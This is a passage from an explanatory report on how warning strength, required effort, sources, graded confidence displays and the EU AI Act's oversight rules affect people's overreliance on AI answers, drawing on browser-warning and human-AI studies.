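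The four parts affect different stages of a person's response. *A Communication–Human Information Processing (C–HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace* (Conzola and Wogalter, 2001) describes how a person notices a warning, pays attention long enough to take in the message, understands it, believes it and becomes motivated to act on it. Failure at any stage can stop the process. Wogalter (2002) adds that attitudes and motivation depend partly on past experience and on the warning's source.

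| Part of strength | Example with an AI answer | Stage it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "This dose may be ten times too high" instead of "AI can make mistakes" | Understanding and believing |
| Prominence | A red box instead of grey small print | Noticing |
| Interruption | A box that covers the answer until the user responds | Noticing |
| Required effort | Retyping the dose before continuing | Reading the message, and acting on it |

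A stronger warning helps only if it addresses the reason people don't follow it. Larger type, for example, doesn't help someone who has read the warning but doesn't believe it.

### Browser warnings in the field

The largest body of evidence comes from web browsers. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded how Firefox and Chrome users responded to 25.4 million full-page security warnings. Some warned of malware, and others of phishing sites, which trick people into giving away passwords. The rest were SSL warnings, which appear when the browser can't confirm that its connection to a website is secure. The table shows how often users continued to the site anyway.

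| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people therefore heeded five of the six warnings. Interrupting people probably helped. In an earlier laboratory experiment that Akhawe and Felt describe, Egelman and colleagues sent fake shopping emails to 60 people. The emails fooled 90% of those who saw Internet Explorer's non-interrupting warning, 45% of those who saw its interrupting warning, and none of those who saw Firefox's.

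SSL warnings may have done worse partly because they are less accurate. Malware and phishing warnings were almost never false alarms. But a badly configured website can trigger an SSL warning when there is no attack, so some of the people who continued past the warning were right to do so.

Design also explains only part of the 37-point gap between the browsers' SSL warnings. Chrome blocked access to certain important sites, such as PayPal, when they had an SSL problem, so its figures left out cases in which users would probably have turned back. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could account for up to 15 points. Firefox also remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome repeated the warning at every visit. Someone who avoided one suspect site and visited another nine times would have continued past 50% of warnings in Firefox and 90% in Chrome.

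Extra clicks don't seem to explain much of why Chrome users continued past SSL warnings more often than Firefox users. Firefox's SSL warning took three clicks to get past, and Chrome's took one. But Chrome users also continued past malware warnings more often, even though Chrome's took two clicks and Firefox's took one. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once and then click as often as necessary.

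Google tested six versions of the SSL warning in Chrome to isolate the effect of design. *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning* (Almuhimedi, 2014) reports that users saw these warnings 130,754 times. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) attributes a third to a half of the difference between the browsers to design.

### Obeying without understanding

Felt and colleagues then wrote a new warning for Chrome. They replaced technical language about certificates with "Your connection is not private" and a short sentence about attackers stealing information. They also changed the design to favour the safe choice. The button for leaving the site was bright blue, while the link for continuing was plain and appeared only after users clicked "Advanced". Randomly chosen users of test versions of Chrome saw one of four warnings.

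| Text | Design | Users who heeded the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

The new text made almost no difference by itself, while the new design nearly doubled the share of people who turned back. After Google released the grey version to everyone, the share rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% several months later. This is good evidence that novelty alone did not cause the improvement. It is weak evidence about frequent warnings, since most Chrome users saw no more than one SSL warning a month.

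The new text hardly improved comprehension. In a separate survey, Felt and colleagues asked what might happen if someone ignored the warning while checking email. Of the people who read the new text, 49.2% chose the correct answer, "A hacker might read your email", over "Your computer might get malware", compared with 37.7% of those who read the old text. Guessing would give 50%. When the warning concerned a bank's website, only 18% of people in each group correctly identified bank statements as the information at risk. Most thought a hacker could also see things like documents on their computer.

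People can therefore obey a warning they don't understand. That is acceptable if leaving is nearly always safe. But the researchers could not tell which warnings were false alarms, so some of the additional people who turned back may not have needed to.

AI answers pose a harder problem because rejecting a right answer also does harm. A chatbot with a bright button marked "Ignore this answer" might reduce overreliance but lead users to reject more right answers. Highlighting a button that opens the source would be better, since checking is useful whether the answer is right or wrong.

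### Making people read the important words

Some designers try to get people to pay more attention to warnings by requiring effort. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) asked people to test online games, one of which seemed to require new software. A box named the software's publisher as either Microsoft or "Miicr0s0ft". One version of the box showed the name in yellow on black. Another made people sweep the mouse across the name before they could install the software, and a third made them retype it.

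In a separate experiment, the researchers used the same designs in a box that people had to dismiss repeatedly. After 150 seconds, a line of text that had never mattered changed to an instruction to press "No" and finish early. The last column shows how many people followed it the first time it appeared.

| Design | Installed from "Microsoft" | Installed from "Miicr0s0ft" | Noticed the changed text after repetition |
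|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63% | 61% | 14% |
| Yellow on black | 65% | 39% | 15% |
| Sweep the mouse | 56% | 36% | 58% |
| Retype the text | 60% | 32% | 74% |

With the ordinary box, people were almost as likely to accept the fake publisher as the real one. Retyping halved installations from the fake publisher and barely affected the others. The bright colours also worked well when people first saw them, but after repetition they were no better than the ordinary box. Retyping, which required effort, continued to work.

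Some people read the name as they retyped it but still installed the software. Of the 31 people who retyped "Miicr0s0ft" and went ahead, 23 could later pick the name out of a list, whereas 44 of the 53 who accepted it from the ordinary box could not. In early trials, people who had recognised the odd spelling often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software. Making them read the name more carefully would not have helped, because they had already noticed the spelling and believed they were protected.

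Requiring more effort isn't always better either. In another experiment, on permission requests, some people had to wait five seconds and others ten. The longer wait reduced approvals of dangerous requests from 27% to 19%, but it also reduced approvals of harmless ones from 36% to 24%. Each group had only about 35 people, but the results suggest that a long wait may simply make people give up.

### Whether required effort survives repetition

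In a follow-up, *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), Bravo-Lillo and colleagues varied how many times people saw the box before its text changed. After more repetitions, far fewer people noticed the change in the ordinary box, but there was no such drop for the two designs that made people sweep over or retype the text. In *Replication* (2019), Busse, Fahl and colleagues repeated part of the experiment and found a less durable effect. The table shows the share of people who noticed the change.

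| Times seen before the change | Ordinary, 2014 | Ordinary, 2019 | Sweep, 2014 | Sweep, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 28% | 58% | 55% |
| 3 | 40% | 22% | 58% | 44% |
| 20 | 21% | 15% | 55% | 37% |

In the replication, sweeping still helped after 20 repetitions, but about a third of the people who would have noticed the change at first no longer did. The typical time spent on the last box before the change also fell, from 32 seconds after one exposure to less than 5 seconds after 20. People sped up partly because they had learned how the box worked, but sweeping the mouse can probably become as automatic as clicking. Retyping should be harder to do without reading, though Busse and colleagues did not test it.

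A second experiment, with 1,236 people, tested motivation. Some participants earned up to 50 cents for accepting messages signed by a university and lost everything they had earned if they accepted one from an unknown sender. The share of wrong choices was 12 to 14 percentage points lower for people with money at stake. Participants in the earlier experiments had little to lose, so they may have seemed more careless than they would be with their own files.

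Poor timing can also undermine a strong warning, because users may not have attention to spare for it. TechRadar's *Here's the reason why vital Windows security alerts are often ignored* describes research at Brigham Young University in which people ignored alerts in up to 90% of cases when they were busy with something else.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

AI research has an equivalent of these dialogs called *cognitive forcing*, which makes people think before they can accept a recommendation. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested it with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to choose before they saw the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait for it or click to request it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately, but did not eliminate it.

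Participants gave the lowest ratings to the cognitive forcing designs that reduced overreliance most. The designs also helped people less if they didn't enjoy effortful thinking. A company that adopted cognitive forcing could therefore annoy its users and still leave those who least enjoy such thinking poorly protected.

Much of the research on language models already includes a form of cognitive forcing, since the usual two-step experiment makes people answer before they see the advice. People can still overrely on the advice, as when dermatologists in Chanda's study gave up right answers for CORA's wrong ones. Answering first gives people an opinion to compare with the AI's, but it doesn't ensure that they can tell which is better.

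Harder forms of forcing have had mixed results. When Bo and colleagues made people work out which answer an argument supported, they rejected more wrong advice but also more right advice. In an experiment by Ashktorab and colleagues, reviewed by Blanchard and colleagues, people used a language model to help write answers based on a document, and some had to write their own answer or read the document first. People often kept their own correct answer and added the AI's text to it, even when the two conflicted.

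Researchers have also begun to apply the method to AI systems that plan their work. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tests it on plans for AI-assisted writing and measures overreliance separately from people's sense of having thought critically. The distinction is useful because someone may feel they have examined a plan thoroughly and still miss a mistake in it.

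### Making a check easier

All these methods put pressure on the user. An alternative is to make errors easier to find. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested this in an experiment with 308 people. Explanations made participants rely more on the AI's answers, both right and wrong. But participants relied less on wrong answers when the AI gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

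Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources make an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation can make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. For example, a chatbot might explain that a museum closes early on Sundays because it has fewer staff. That sounds sensible, but it doesn't show that the museum closes early, which a user could check in seconds with a link to its opening hours. Sun (2026) adds in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that an explanation can be clear and persuasive without reflecting how the model reached its answer, which may give people unjustified confidence.

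An inconsistency is even easier to check because the reader doesn't have to leave the page. If a chatbot gives one river's length as 6,000 kilometres and another's as 5,000, then concludes that the second is longer, anyone who compares the two figures can see the mistake. But a false answer may be consistent, so users can't rely on finding a contradiction.

In another study in Blanchard and colleagues' review, interventions that drew attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims. People may also treat a link as proof without opening it. A short quotation from the source beside the claim would probably help more than a row of icons.

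Descriptions of an AI's typical failures help by telling people where to look for errors. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested them with 225 people who were detecting fake reviews or classifying satellite images or birds. The descriptions helped people spot the AI's failures and could also lead them to rely on it more where it was accurate.

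A failure description also doesn't need to appear with every answer, so it should cause less habituation. However, someone has to discover the failure pattern first, and users have to recognise the cases that fit it. An update to the AI can make the description wrong, so developers would have to test for known failures after each update and withdraw descriptions that no longer apply.

### Warnings with more than one level

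A graded warning becomes stronger as the probability of an error rises. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) called this a *likelihood alarm display* and tested versions that used colours or spoken phrases. Participants tracked a moving target while monitoring a set of numbers for signs of a problem. The researchers found that graded alarms could help people divide their attention between the tasks and did not necessarily add to their mental load.

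The strict and lenient warnings from the earlier example show why grades are useful. Suppose one detector produces both, marking an answer red if it meets the strict threshold and amber if it meets only the lenient one.

| Mark | Answers | Wrong answers | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | about 30 | 10 | 34% |
| Amber | about 182 | 6 | 3.3% |
| None | 788 | 4 | 0.5% |

Suppose a check takes one minute and always finds the error. A user who would lose ten minutes to an error should check only the red answers, one who would lose an hour should also check the amber ones, and one who would lose a working day should check everything. Grades let all three users choose the threshold that suits them, which a single fixed threshold can't do.

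*Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014) compared graded alarms with ordinary ones while participants did two tasks at once. With graded alarms, people reported more trust, complied more often and performed better at both tasks. Performance was best when they could also check an alarm against the underlying data. Being able to check reduced performance on the other task for people with ordinary alarms but not for people with graded ones, presumably because the grades helped them tell which alarms were worth checking.

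There is some evidence that this works with language models. In an experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, also covered in Blanchard and colleagues' review, people used an AI search tool to choose between cars. Colour-coded highlighting based on the tool's confidence helped them spot incorrect information and make more accurate choices. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, however, shading uncertain words did not help people pick out wrong answers. The results may differ because a figure for a car is easier to look up than a difficult medical claim.

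Graded warnings also depend on the quality of the confidence scores behind them. GPT-5.6-sol's ratings are uniformly high, so a display based on them would rarely change colour, however many levels it had.

### If every warning is strong

A common objection to strong warnings is that they lose their meaning if designers use them for everything. If the amber answers in the example above also turn red, the display becomes the lenient warning again, and the user with ten minutes at stake has no good reason to check any red answer.

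Felt and colleagues reserved red backgrounds in Chrome for malware and phishing warnings because SSL warnings produced more false alarms. They feared that people who confused the two kinds would lose faith in the malware and phishing warnings. A distinctive look also helps protect serious warnings from habituation to routine ones.

But the objection applies mainly to the wording and appearance of warnings. A box that makes people retype a word draws their attention to that word even if every box does the same, so the required effort can work without indicating how likely an error is.

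Stronger warnings take more of users' time and patience. If each warning adds four seconds, roughly what sweeping the mouse added once people had learned to do it, then 30 warnings add two minutes and 212 add about 14. Users may also turn the warnings off or switch to a product without them, and then the warnings no longer protect them. Some people in an earlier browser study asked to switch browsers because Firefox's warning was too hard to get past, and many Claude Code users turn off permission prompts. Mozilla's *Designing Better Security Warnings* describes a later redesign meant partly to stop people from leaving Firefox when they met a warning.

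Designers therefore have good reason to limit the strongest measures to cases where an error is both fairly likely and hard to undo, or so harmful that even a small chance of it justifies the delay. An agent might make the user type a folder's name before deleting the only copy, but it should not require similar confirmation before running a routine test.

### The European rule on automation bias

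Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers must supply these systems in a way that enables overseers to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on their output, which the Act calls *automation bias*. Overseers must also be able to interpret the output, disregard it and stop the system.

There is little evidence that awareness of automation bias is enough, so a notice saying "Beware of automation bias" may not meet the first requirement. Planted errors misled the Pakistani physicians despite their training, and the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who knew of security problems with agents were no more careful about approving actions.

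A better design would help overseers act on that awareness. For example, a recruiter who uses AI to rank job applications could score some of them herself before seeing the AI's ranking, then compare the two. The system could link each claim about an applicant to the relevant line of their CV, mark doubtful rankings with one of two levels of doubt, and describe its known weaknesses, such as underrating people who have taken career breaks.

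The recruiter's employer could also plant an occasional error and tell her afterwards whether she caught it. This would supply the feedback that people needed in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, and measure whether oversight was working. If she caught nine out of ten planted errors in January and four out of ten in June, the employer would know that her checking had got worse, even if she passed a quiz on automation bias. No experiment has tested this whole combination, and it would fail if she had to approve an application every ten seconds.

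When a system identifies a person remotely from biometric data, such as their face, the EU AI Act requires more than awareness of overreliance. Article 14 generally forbids anyone to act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with exceptions for some police, border and asylum work. This is a very strong form of required effort, reserved for cases where a mistake could lead to the wrong person's arrest. It adds most protection if the two people examine the images independently, because two reviewers who both defer to the AI will make the same mistake.
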